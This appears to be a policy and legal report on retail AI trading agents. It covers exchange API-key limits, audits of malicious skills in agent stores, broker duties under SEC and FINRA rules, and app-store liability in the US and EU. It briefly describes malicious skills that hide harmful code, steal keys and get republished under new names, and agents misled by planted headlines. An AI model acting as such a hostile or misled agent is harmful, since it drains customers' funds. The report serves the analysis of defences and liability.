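Customers can switch off Binance's restriction, and some bot makers tell them to. SageMaster's *Create Binance API Key* gives customers steps for disabling it and clicking past Binance's risk warning. Binance also dropped its older expiry rule in October 2023, according to a note on its *Updates to API Key Permission Rules (2021-07-26)* (2021). Other exchanges were slower to require address restrictions, and only four had done so according to Bitsgap's *Updating API Key Permissions with Trusted IP Addresses*, an undated help page from another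 bot maker.

India's rules for retail algorithms go further than any of these. Because brokers there end API sessions daily, a leaked key would probably be useless by the next morning.

None of the exchanges appears to have published figures for thefts through API keys before and after these changes. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the exchanges cancelled the leaked 3Commas keys at about the same time, which would have reduced thefts on its own. The case for address restrictions therefore rests on how they work. That is a fairly good reason to think they protect against copied keys, but it doesn't help estimate how many customers have turned the protection off.

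### Agent stores

Researchers have published many audits of agent stores in 2026, but almost all of them count bad skills at a single moment, so most can't measure the effect of delisting. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which covered 31,132 skills collected in December 2025, warns that stores and users have probably removed malicious skills more often than harmless ones, and an audit misses any skill removed before it began. An auditor who finds ten malicious skills can't tell whether the store had already deleted ten others or a thousand.

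*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) comes closest to comparing stores. Its sample has 3,947 listings from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, two stores with different publishing rules, all scanned between 28 July and 25 August 2026. But the sample deliberately excludes the most popular skills and those that nobody used. Publishers on skillsmp also had an average of 4.1 listings each in the sample, compared with 1.7 on ClawHub, so a few careless publishers could raise one store's rate. Publishers who expect to fail one store's checks can also use the other store instead.

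Comparing harm at one store before and after a rule change, such as ClawHub's move to checks before publication, would avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to find out which skills had harmed users.

Users may learn little from a store's own safety ratings. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) looked at how several stores graded skills for software development. On one of them, SkillHub, 81.9% of these skills were rated "Good" for safety, the rest were "Average", and none were "Poor". SkillHub may reject poor skills before listing them, but if it doesn't, users learn very little from these ratings.

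High failure rates can be just as uninformative. *Context Matters* (2026) points out that a scanner that flags a large share of a store's skills may be finding many malicious skills or raising many false alarms. Researchers also often count weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit in which 26.1% of skills had at least one such weakness, but a badly written skill may never cause a loss.

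Malicious skills get past the stores' checks. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) tested a new detector on skills that people could still install. Of the 238 flagged skills on which the researchers reached a decision, about 83% were malicious, and 82 skills hid their harmful part inside something that looked legitimate. The results show that better scanners are possible, but they don't show how many people installed those skills or lost money to them.

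Deleting a skill may not keep it out for long. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes attackers who publish the same malicious skill again under a new name or author, and often upload many at a time. A store therefore has to recognise copies and make new accounts hard enough to get that attackers eventually give up.

### Grading the practices

Brokers can fill these gaps more easily than outside researchers because they can see both the agent's permissions and the customer's losses. For example, if Robinhood rolled out trade approvals for outside agents to customers in a roughly random order, it could compare losses with and without approvals to learn whether they help. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

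The table grades the evidence for each practice. "Strong" means researchers compared losses with and without the practice in similar groups. "Moderate" means they measured something close to harm, but other differences between the groups could explain the result. "Weak" means the evidence is a plausible mechanism, a single incident or a company's own claim. A practice with a low grade may still work well.

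| Practice | Harm it targets | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Thieves and banned sellers who return | No comparison of losses; one developer used at least six Google Play accounts | None found |
| Licence checks | Fraud by unauthorised firms | Google reports fewer complaints about scam adverts but gives no figures; the FCA still found such adverts three years later | Weak |
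| Code scanning | Malware and stolen passwords | Kotzias and colleagues found that a smaller share of installs from Google Play were unwanted than of installs from other stores or websites, but Google also uses other checks | Moderate for phone apps, weak for agent skills |
| Backtests | Bad strategies | Backtests of 888 strategies on Quantopian were a poor guide to later results | Fairly good evidence that they help little |
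| Permission limits | Theft through a stolen key or a hostile agent | The 3Commas thieves didn't need withdrawal rights; address restrictions should stop copied keys, but there are no loss figures | Weak |
| Order caps | Oversized orders and fast losses | Heimer and Simsek found that the US cap on borrowing cut the heaviest borrowers' losses by about 40% | Strong for caps on borrowing; none found for caps on the size of an agent's orders |
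| Payout holds | Sellers who cheat buyers and disappear | No study; the MQL5 Market's one-week hold is too short to expose a bad strategy | None found |
| Delisting | Harm to new users | No loss figures from MetaTrader's removal by Apple; attackers republish deleted skills | None found |
| Revoking access | Harm to existing users | HAPI's dates suggest that cancelling the 3Commas keys a month earlier would have saved about $12 million | Weak |

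## What must a broker answer for when an outside agent loses money?

A US broker is responsible for how it handles an order, no matter who or what placed it, but it may not be responsible for the decision to place the order. That depends mostly on whether the broker made a recommendation to the customer, and regulators have not explained how to judge this when an outside agent makes the decision. Robinhood's terms assign losses from an outside agent's decisions to the customer, but a broker's terms do not determine its legal duties.

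Two bodies set most of a broker's duties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of the securities markets. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body, writes rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA oversees about 3,184 firms, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

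### Limits on every order

US law already requires some controls on individual orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the market access rule, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers with sellers. Such a broker must set a credit limit for each customer in advance and block any order that would exceed it. It must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or look like accidental duplicates. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

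SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that brokers need risk management controls for all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them from programmed instructions. An AI agent doesn't follow programmed instructions in quite the sense the staff had in mind, but because the requirement covers all orders, there is little room for an exception.

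The broker must also manage the controls itself. It may buy the software from another company, but only from one that is independent of the customer. A limit inside the customer's agent, such as a default setting that keeps live trading off, therefore cannot replace the broker's own limit.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's first case under the rule was against Knight Capital, a stock trading firm. According to the SEC (2013), Knight moved some code in its order-sending program in 2005, which broke a function that it did not intend to use but had left in the program. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders set off the broken function. The program did not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders.

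In 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. It traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

Knight didn't compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it, a check that would probably have exposed the fault almost at once. It also hadn't connected the account that received the shares to its automatic limits on the firm's overall exposure. Before trading began, a group of staff received 97 automatic emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them.

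Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Most of the charges were for missing safeguards, not the bug itself. If a broker let an outside agent flood the market with orders, blaming the agent would therefore be a poor defence, because the rule required the broker to have controls that would stop them.

The case is less encouraging for customers because Knight lost its own money through its own faulty program, and the $12 million was a penalty rather than compensation.

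### What the order limits miss

The market access rule exists to protect brokers and markets. A credit limit stops customers from running up losses that the broker would have to cover. An agent that spends all $2,000 in a cash account on a bad stock causes no such loss. A $1,600 order, which is 80% of that customer's money, is an ordinary size for the broker.

The rule should help when an agent repeats an order by mistake. Suppose an agent means to buy $20 of a stock, misses the confirmation and sends the same order 100 times in a minute. A broker with good duplicate checks would reject most of those orders. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of what its examiners find, criticises brokers that lack reasonable checks of this kind or set limits that are unreasonable for their type of business. A maximum order size of $500,000 may suit a broker's wealthy customers, but it would never affect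 a $2,000 account, so agent accounts arguably need lower limits of their own.

FINRA also suggests checking orders against a stock's usual trading volume, especially for thinly traded stocks. This check wouldn't stop thousands of agents from buying on the same false story, since a single $1,600 order is only 0.08% of the volume in a stock that trades $2 million a day.

A small broker that reaches exchanges only through a larger one is not subject to the rule. The larger broker has to comply instead, and the SEC's staff treat the small broker as its customer. The larger broker might reasonably allow a small broker with 10,000 customers to trade $20 million. If one customer's agent traded out of control, it would use up very little of that limit. The larger broker may ask for assurances that the small one limits its own customers, but the staff describe this as optional.

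The rule also excludes futures, which Webull lets agents trade, and covers only securities. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, believes most crypto tokens are not securities, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Chairman Paul Atkins Says ‘Crypto’s Time Has Come’*. When an agent trades stocks, futures and crypto through one app, this protection may therefore cover only the stocks.

### Other duties that come with handling an order

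A broker must try to get its customer the best price reasonably available, a duty called best execution. This matters at brokers such as Robinhood, which earn money by sending orders to trading firms. But the duty covers only the price, not the choice of stock. If an agent mistakenly buys 20 shares at $10.05 when they were available at $10.00, and the stock falls to $6, the customer has lost $81, of which best execution covers $1.

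Brokers must also supervise their own business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that this includes written procedures for work they outsource. A broker may be right when it tells customers that it doesn't supervise their agents, but it must still supervise its own staff and the systems that receive the agents' orders.

Those systems should check for market manipulation, since FINRA criticises brokers that don't review completed trades for it. In December 2026 FINRA reported that criminals increasingly use stolen logins to push up the prices of small stocks (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Agents misled by a planted story would produce a similar pattern of sudden buying across many accounts. A broker that already watches for hijacked accounts could probably spot this too, though only after the first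 customers had bought.

It is harder to decide who is to blame if the agent manipulates the market. One example is spoofing, which means placing an order intending to cancel it before it is filled. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that the US ban on spoofing in futures depends on intent, and that an agent may place and withdraw orders without any person having intended it. The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their algorithms, but it is unclear how far that applies to software that works out its own approach. The lawyers read Robinhood's terms as making the customer responsible for any violations by the agent. Those terms don't bind a regulator, which could still ask why the broker failed to notice.

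Brokers have to keep records of the orders they receive, which should show what arrived and when. The agent's maker normally has the record of the conversation that led to the order, so a customer who claims never to have asked for a trade may need records from both companies.

Finally, a broker must not mislead its customers. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, cites the SEC's case against BlueCrest Capital. The investment firm used an algorithm to trade a large part of its clients' money but told them only about "quantitative strategies". The algorithm was doing worse than the firm's human traders. A broker could face a similar complaint if it advertised that customers approve every trade without making clear that some agents could trade without approval.

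### Did the broker recommend anything?

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker that makes a recommendation to an ordinary customer must put that customer's interests ahead of its own. It must consider the costs, the customer's finances and goals, and reasonable alternatives. The broker has no such duty when a customer chooses a stock without a recommendation.

Brokers can argue that the customer is responsible for an outside agent's choices, because the customer picked the agent, connected it, wrote its instructions and can disconnect it. LexBlog notes that Robinhood's disclosures treat the agent's investment decisions as the customer's own. The broker also can't see what the agent told the customer, so it can't judge whether the advice was suitable. If it had to pay for every bad choice, it would in effect be insuring software it had never examined, and it would probably stop accepting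 homemade agents.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any contract term in which a customer agrees to waive compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules. A broker therefore can't remove a duty by announcing that it doesn't supervise agents. It can only argue that the duty never arose because it recommended nothing. That argument is strong, but it depends on how the broker behaved rather than on the disclaimer.

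The SEC decides whether a message was a recommendation from the circumstances, including whether a customer could reasonably take it as a call to action and how closely the broker tailored it to that customer. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy a stock whenever it falls 2% is addressed to everyone and names no stock, so it probably isn't a recommendation. A notification urging a particular customer to open an agent account would come much closer to being one.

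Such a notification could matter because Regulation Best Interest covers recommendations about account types as well as individual stocks. Almazora reported that SEC examiners would focus on account-type recommendations in fiscal 2027. Almazora doesn't mention agent accounts, but the same reasoning could apply to them.

Suppose a broker knows that a 70-year-old customer has $40,000 in savings and sends her a message suggesting that she move $10,000 into an account for an agent. She connects one, and it loses $6,000. She could ask why the broker thought it was in her interest to let software trade a quarter of her savings, even if she could not claim that the broker recommended the stocks. The broker's disclaimer would not be a sufficient answer.

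The broker's argument is weaker for an agent built into its own app. An agent that proposes a purchase and waits for approval, as Robinhood's does by default, closely resembles a broker phoning a customer with a stock tip. With approvals off, it resembles a manager with discretion over the account, normally a job for a registered investment adviser. Either way, it is hard to argue that the customer is acting without advice.

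Robinhood says an agent's suggestion is like one from the internet or a friend. Debevoise is much stricter about firms that use AI to make recommendations, and writes that there is no "GenAI made me do it" defence. A firm that can't explain why its software chose a security will also struggle to show that it considered the alternatives. Debevoise was writing about AI that firms and their staff use, so its reasoning fits a built-in agent far better than one the customer brings.

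The table applies these duties to five ways of losing money. The last column is a judgement, since a regulator can penalise a broker without getting the customer's money back.

| What went wrong | Broker's main duty | How much of the loss it might reach |
|---|---|---|
| An outside agent sends the same order 100 times | Market access rule | The duplicates, if the broker's checks were unreasonable |
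| The broker fills an order at a poor price | Best execution | The difference in price |
| An outside agent buys on a false headline | None, unless the broker steered the customer towards agent trading | Probably nothing |
| A built-in agent suggests an unsuitable stock | Regulation Best Interest, if this was a recommendation | Possibly all of it |
| The broker wrongly tells customers that they approve every trade | Anti-fraud rules | Trades the customer would have refused |

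Outside agents that trade badly, or believe something false, are the hardest for customers to do anything about.

### The SEC chairman and the 13 questions

In a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He added that the SEC would not dictate which models firms used, and warned that errors could spread very quickly if many firms adopted the same tools. Atkins was speaking as chairman and not for the whole commission.

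Atkins's principle works well for a built-in agent, which the broker plainly deploys. With an outside agent, the broker provides the account, another company provides the software and the customer connects the two. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) asks which of them deployed the tool. The most natural answer is probably the customer, but the broker deployed the connector. If the connector's order tool bought 100 shares when the agent had correctly ordered $100 worth, the principle would make the broker responsible for the mistake.

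House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman raised the problem with Atkins in a letter of 23 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. The sixth question, the most important for customers, was whether using an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's obligations.

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC approved agentic trading before it began, and whether the agency has required limits on funding or order size. They asked when an agent's maker must register, what the maker is liable for, and whether the SEC had studied herding and prompt injection. Finally, they asked whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

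The letter doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, as Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* points out. It asks the SEC to return to the subject of a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive software. The SEC had already withdrawn that proposal, according to InnReg, a compliance company.

By 13 August, elmerdata.ai had found no public reply, which isn't very surprising because the letter came from members of the minority party, who couldn't force the SEC to answer. The SEC may also have replied privately. Meanwhile, brokers have kept adding products, and the closest thing customers have to an answer is the terms the brokers wrote for themselves.

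Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* reported in June that no regulator had written rules specifically for AI agents that trade retail accounts, and that US and European regulators were applying their existing rules.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA has given more detailed advice, but about agents that firms are "exploring and developing" themselves rather than outside agents. Its 2026 report, published in December 2025, warned that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user authorised, or take actions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict what the agent does.

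A month later, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a senior FINRA official, Ruppert, described the agents that brokers were starting to explore, including agents for catching fraud, writing software, handling customers' requests, and devising and carrying out trading strategies. The post created no new requirements.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. Almazora reported that FINRA's suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also suggested keeping agents away from systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts.

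That last suggestion makes sense for an agent that helps a broker's staff summarise documents or answer emails, but not for a customer's trading agent, which would have nothing left to do. The report is therefore best read as advice on the agents that firms use in their own work. A customer could still cite it as evidence of what careful firms do, but a broker could fairly reply that FINRA was writing about a different kind of agent.

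The rest of the list is still a useful test of a broker's product. Robinhood does well on shutdown but less well on narrow access, since an outside agent can read all the customer's accounts. Robinhood's order log doesn't include everything the agent read before placing the orders, which an investigator would need if a planted headline had misled the agent.

FINRA recommends that brokers check the vendors of their most important systems before hiring them and regularly afterwards, record which version of each product they use, and cut off a vendor's access when the relationship ends. The laboratory that supplies the model for a broker's built-in agent is clearly a vendor, but the unknown developer of an outside agent usually isn't, because the customer chose the product and the broker has no contract with its maker. A broker can therefore follow this advice without checking the outside developer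 at all, even though it must closely examine a famous laboratory. SEBI avoided this problem by making the outside provider the broker's legal agent.

### When an agent's maker might have to register

The agent's maker might need its own licence. Under US law, a broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others, and an investment adviser is someone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay. Debevoise concludes that a company could be a broker if its AI tool places trades for others, depending on what the tool does, and could be an adviser if its tool gives investment advice.

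People who write an agent only for their own account are neither advisers nor brokers, since they aren't acting for anyone else. A company that charges $30 a month for an agent that picks and buys stocks looks a lot like an adviser, because it is paid to decide what its customers should own. If it also took a fee on each trade, it would look more like a broker as well.

A general assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT is harder to classify. Its maker charges for a subscription, and some users ask it which shares to buy, but most of its work has nothing to do with securities. The maker could argue that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice, although that argument would be weaker if it advertised the assistant as a trader.

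In a statement of 13 April 2026, reprinted in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026), the SEC's staff described crypto trading interfaces whose providers could operate without registering as brokers. With these interfaces, the user decides what to trade, how much and at what price, and the software turns those choices into instructions that the user signs and sends from a wallet only the user controls.

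The staff attached many conditions. The provider may not recommend particular trades, hold users' money, or take or route orders. It must charge a fixed fee that doesn't depend on which product the user buys or where the trade takes place. The software must follow objective, verifiable rules that the provider has disclosed, and it may not use discretion.

An AI agent that chooses stocks would fail several of these conditions because it recommends trades or decides on them, and nobody can check a language model's next decision against a published rule. Its maker would not necessarily have to register as a broker, because the staff promised only not to object to providers who meet the conditions and did not say that all others are brokers. The statement also covers only crypto assets that are securities, and it expires after five years unless the SEC acts sooner.

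The comparison helps most in separating two ways of using the same agent. A customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of a named stock whenever it falls 2% has chosen the stock, the amount and the trigger, so the agent is mainly carrying out instructions. If the customer then asks it to find some promising companies and invest $1,000, the agent chooses the stocks. The maker sold the same product in both cases and may not know in advance how customers will use it. A registration rule that classified the product only once would therefore be too strict for the first use or too loose for the second.

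SEC Chairman Atkins has said that the agency should consider how its definition of a broker applies to blockchain trading software, possibly with new rules that exempt some of it. He did not announce anything similar for agents that trade ordinary shares. According to LexBlog, the SEC may settle the question case by case through enforcement, which could mean years of litigation.

An investment adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty, so if an agent's maker were registered as one, a customer whose agent traded recklessly could hold the maker to those duties. Brokers could also look up the maker's registration before accepting its agent, as long as they confirmed that the maker was not impersonating a registered firm.

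The cost would fall mainly on small developers, who would need compliance staff and legal advice before they could sell a $30 subscription. Some would give up, and others would probably sell fixed strategies that customers choose, or publish the code for free and leave customers to run it. A customer who ran free code from an anonymous developer would again have a broker that never examined the agent, and nobody else to ask for compensation if it lost money.

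## When is a store liable for what it lists?

A customer who can't recover a loss from the broker or the agent's maker may turn to the store that listed the agent. In the US, the store can usually defeat a claim that it should never have listed the product, but it has a weaker defence if it misled customers about its checks. In the European Union, liability depends more on what the store knew and whether it appeared to be the seller.

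### What a store's terms can do

Under MetaQuotes' *Market Terms of Use Agreement*, buyers take trading robots "as is" and accept all the risk of how well the robots perform. MetaQuotes also excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, but only "to the extent not prohibited by law", and European law prohibits many such exclusions.

MetaQuotes chose the law of Cyprus, an EU member, where courts must disregard unfair terms in consumer contracts. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Petruchová* (2019) that people who trade currencies can count as consumers. In that case, a Czech customer of a Cypriot currency broker sued in the Czech Republic, although her contract required disputes to go to the courts of Cyprus.

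MetaQuotes tells buyers that the developer handles support and complaints, but that MetaQuotes itself sells them the licence. EU consumer law makes the business that supplies digital content responsible if the content doesn't match its description. If a buyer pays $300 for a robot that never places the stop-loss orders mentioned in its description, the buyer could argue that MetaQuotes owes a repair or a refund. If the robot also lost $9,000, that money would be harder to recover, because damages depend on national law and the buyer would have to prove that the missing orders caused the loss.

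A store's terms with developers can let it recover losses from them. Anthropic requires developers to promise that their software is lawful and follows Anthropic's directory policy, and to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering any claims that arise from the software. Its earlier terms for connectors also included the indemnity. If a user won $20,000 from Anthropic over a listed connector, Anthropic could demand the money from the developer, but it would collect nothing if the developer was a thief who had signed up under a false name. Users are not parties to these terms, so the terms take away none of their rights, but users probably can't enforce the developer's promises either.

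Developers also accept that a listing does not make them Anthropic's legal agents, whereas SEBI imposed the reverse on Indian brokers. That term helps Anthropic but doesn't settle whether developers are its agents, since US courts consider how much control one party has over the other as well as what the contract calls them.

### Fake wallets in Apple's store

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, so a service that moderated nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides.

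Hadona Diep downloaded an app called Toast Plus from Apple's App Store in March 2021 and typed in the private key to her cryptocurrency, according to the Northern District of California's *Diep v. Apple*. She alleges that the app imitated a genuine wallet to steal from its users. She lost about $5,000 and her fellow plaintiff, Ryumei Nagao, lost about $500,000, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230* (2024).

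In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims that Apple was wrong to approve an app, or failed to monitor or remove it. Section 230 did not bar consumer protection claims that Apple had misled people about its review process, because those claims concerned Apple's own statements. Apple's terms of service could not bar them either, because under California and Maryland law a company can generally limit its liability for negligence, breach of contract and other people's conduct, but not for its own false or fraudulent statements. The plaintiffs had not yet explained how Apple's statements misled them, so the court let them rewrite that part of the complaint and did not decide whether they should win.

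Other victims have also struggled to show this. Sandeep Kapil lost $1,236,000 through Digicoins, a fake crypto app from the App Store. In *Kapil v. Apple* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed his claims and those of two other plaintiffs, with permission to amend, because they had not identified which of Apple's statements they had relied on or when they had read them. The judge also rejected their request for restitution, the return of money that a defendant has wrongly received, because Apple had never received the stolen money.

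A newer complaint, *Ramirez et al v Apple Inc* (2026), filed on 24 July, covers Apple's statements more thoroughly. The plaintiffs, three men who say they lost over $1.8 million between them to a fake version of the Sparrow bitcoin wallet, quote assurances from Apple going back to 2007, including its statement that reviewing every app helps to keep malware out. The thefts took place between May and August 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026). Each man will probably still have to show which assurances he saw before he downloaded the app.

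The three also claim that the App Store is a defective product. The Ninth Circuit allows people to sue over a product's design unless the feature they object to is part of publishing, and deciding which apps to list is among the clearest examples of publishing by a store.

Even a claim about a store's own statements can fail. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, from around September 2026, a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action that accused Google of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. The dismissal is hard to reconcile with *Diep*, which is not binding precedent. One possible explanation is that if a store's safety claim is false only because the store listed a bad app, a complaint about that claim comes close to blaming the store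 for listing the app.

A store that loses the Section 230 argument early may now have to finish the lawsuit before it can appeal. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the law gives companies a defence to liability but not immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and costly cases. That prospect should also give victims with a plausible claim a better chance of a settlement.

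### Taking a cut of the payment

Apple, Google and Meta process purchases inside the apps they distribute and keep 30%. People who bought virtual chips in casino-style games sued all three for processing payments that the players say were illegal under state gambling laws. One player estimates spending $220,000.

In *In Re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California held that Section 230 did not protect the companies from claims over processing illegal gambling payments. The judge considered where the legal duty came from and whether it would force the companies to monitor other people's content. The ban on processing these payments applies to PayPal and Stripe as much as to Apple, so the duty doesn't depend on Apple being a publisher. Apple could also obey the ban without reviewing any apps, by letting developers use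 outside payment companies. That could be very expensive for Apple, but the judge held that the expense did not make monitoring necessary. The same judge had ruled earlier that Section 230 did protect the companies from claims over promoting the games and helping developers increase revenue.

Apple and Google still defeated most of the claims, as Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) reported. Many states let gamblers recover money only from the "winner" of a bet, and a store that earns the same commission whatever the outcome has not won anything. If Section 230 does not protect a store, a court must still decide whether the store broke the law.

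The judge allowed an immediate appeal on Section 230, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. Google (2026) argues that distributing content for pay is publishing and that its payment processing is part of that publishing. The privacy group EPIC replies in *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) that Google's argument would let app stores facilitate unlawful transactions with an immunity that other payment processors lack.

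Judges in the same district issued the first rulings in the casino and Toast Plus cases on the same day in 2022. Goldman suggested in *Section 230 Protect Apple's App Store from Claims Over Cryptocurrency Theft* that Diep's ability to use the casino argument might depend on whether Apple had processed payments for Toast Plus, the wallet app. Even if it had, the cases would still differ, because the casino players complained about the payments themselves and Diep complained about a theft that happened elsewhere.

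### European rules on hosting and selling

The EU's Digital Services Act also protects companies that host other people's content, but once they know that something is illegal, they must remove it quickly to stay protected. In a claim for damages, a host also loses protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious.

Suppose a user reports on 3 March that a listed agent has emptied her wallet, and sends the store the transaction records. The agent steals from someone else on 15 March, and the store doesn't remove it until 20 March. The second victim has a much stronger claim than the first because the store had been warned. Under the reasoning in *Diep*, though, a US court would probably treat both alike, since failing to remove an app is a publishing decision.

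An online marketplace also can't use the hosting protection against some consumer claims if an average consumer would think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, was supplying the product. An agent that appears inside the store's own assistant, with the store's design and payment screen, might give that impression, though displaying the developer's name prominently would make that less likely.

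The Act also requires marketplaces to identify their sellers. Before a trader can sell to consumers, the marketplace must obtain the trader's contact details, identity document, payment account details and any business registration number, and make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable. A robbed customer would then have a better chance of finding someone to sue. A user can also seek compensation from the store for losses caused by its breach of the Act, for example if it skipped these checks and the thief disappeared.

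The seller checks don't apply to small companies' marketplaces, or to stores where hobbyists give their work away. It is unclear whether they apply to a directory of connectors, since a connector often links to a service where the user already has an account and may buy nothing through the directory. They clearly matter for Apple's and Google's app stores, which are among the very large platforms that the European Commission supervises directly. In September 2025 the Commission asked both companies how they deal with fraudulent apps, including fake banking apps.

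### Defective software and purely financial loss

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It explicitly covers software, and manufacturers can't use their terms of service to avoid liability. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was covered. The new directive does not cover free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, which would exclude many hobbyists' skills.

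The directive also covers few of the losses that trading agents cause. Victims can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. Financial loss alone is not enough, so the directive doesn't cover the loss when an agent buys a bad stock.

The directive probably doesn't cover stolen cryptocurrency either, because the thief has moved the coins without damaging or destroying them. The result might be different if an agent accidentally erased the only copy of a wallet's private key. The agent would have destroyed data, and the user could try to claim the value of the unreachable coins as a resulting loss.

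A store that only lists other companies' products faces little risk of liability under the directive. An online platform can become liable if it looks like the supplier under the Digital Services Act's test and the victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU. It can avoid liability by naming such a company within a month of the victim's request. A store that had checked its sellers could easily do this unless all the companies behind the product were outside the EU.

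Europe's planned payment rules are likely to put more pressure on platforms. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that platforms should compensate banks and payment companies that have repaid a defrauded customer, if the platform had been told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. The rules will apply only after a transition period. The platform will pay the bank rather than the victim, so someone who loses coins from a wallet outside the banking system gains nothing directly. But a bank sees many victims of the same scam, so it can report a fake app with better evidence than any one victim has.

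### Does checking products make a store more liable?

A store might reasonably fear that reviewing agents will only expose it to lawsuits from people the agents harm. In general, a person who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no duty to take it on. Endorsing a product can also create liability. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval but had neither made nor sold them.

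Section 230 removes much of this risk for online stores. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman said that a Yahoo employee had promised to take down fake profiles of her, but Yahoo left them up. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for carelessly failing to remove them, since removing content is part of publishing, but that she could sue over the broken promise. By the same reasoning, Section 230 usually protects a store that reviews an agent badly, but may not protect one that promised a particular check and never did it. Section 230 can still block a contract claim, however. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it protected Meta from a claim that cancelling a news site's account broke an agreement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*.

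In Europe, a store does not lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith, but what it finds counts as knowledge. If a reviewer notes that an agent sends private keys to an unknown server and the store lists the agent anyway, the store can't claim it didn't know.

In the EU, promoting a product is legally riskier for a store than checking it. The EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a marketplace that helps promote particular offers may be too actively involved to claim the hosting protection for them. The men who lost money to the fake Sparrow wallet allege that Apple featured it in curated collections of crypto apps, according to Cult of Mac. That might well count against Apple in a European court, but the judge in the casino cases ruled that Section 230 covered promotion.

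So vetting does not add much liability, but advertising it can. A store that checks nothing and promises nothing still faces the least legal risk in US courts, which is a poor incentive. It is best for stores to describe their checks accurately, as Anthropic does when it warns that its closer review is not a security audit. But users will notice the word "Verified" on a listing before they read the warning, and a court would probably consider what a reasonable customer would understand from the two together.

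### A drained wallet

Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an agent she found in a store. She connects it to a wallet holding $20,000 in cryptocurrency, and the agent sends all of it to a stranger.

| The store's role | In the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Only lists the agent | Section 230 bars claims over the listing; she may have a claim if the store misled her about its checks | Protected until it knew, or the theft should have been obvious to it |
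| Also takes a fee | Little changes, unless the payment itself was unlawful or the store moved the stolen money | More likely to have to check sellers, and to look like the seller |
| Also supplies the model | Section 230 is weaker if the model helped to cause the theft; she must still prove fault or a defect | The hosting protection may not cover what the model wrote; she still needs a claim that covers financial loss |

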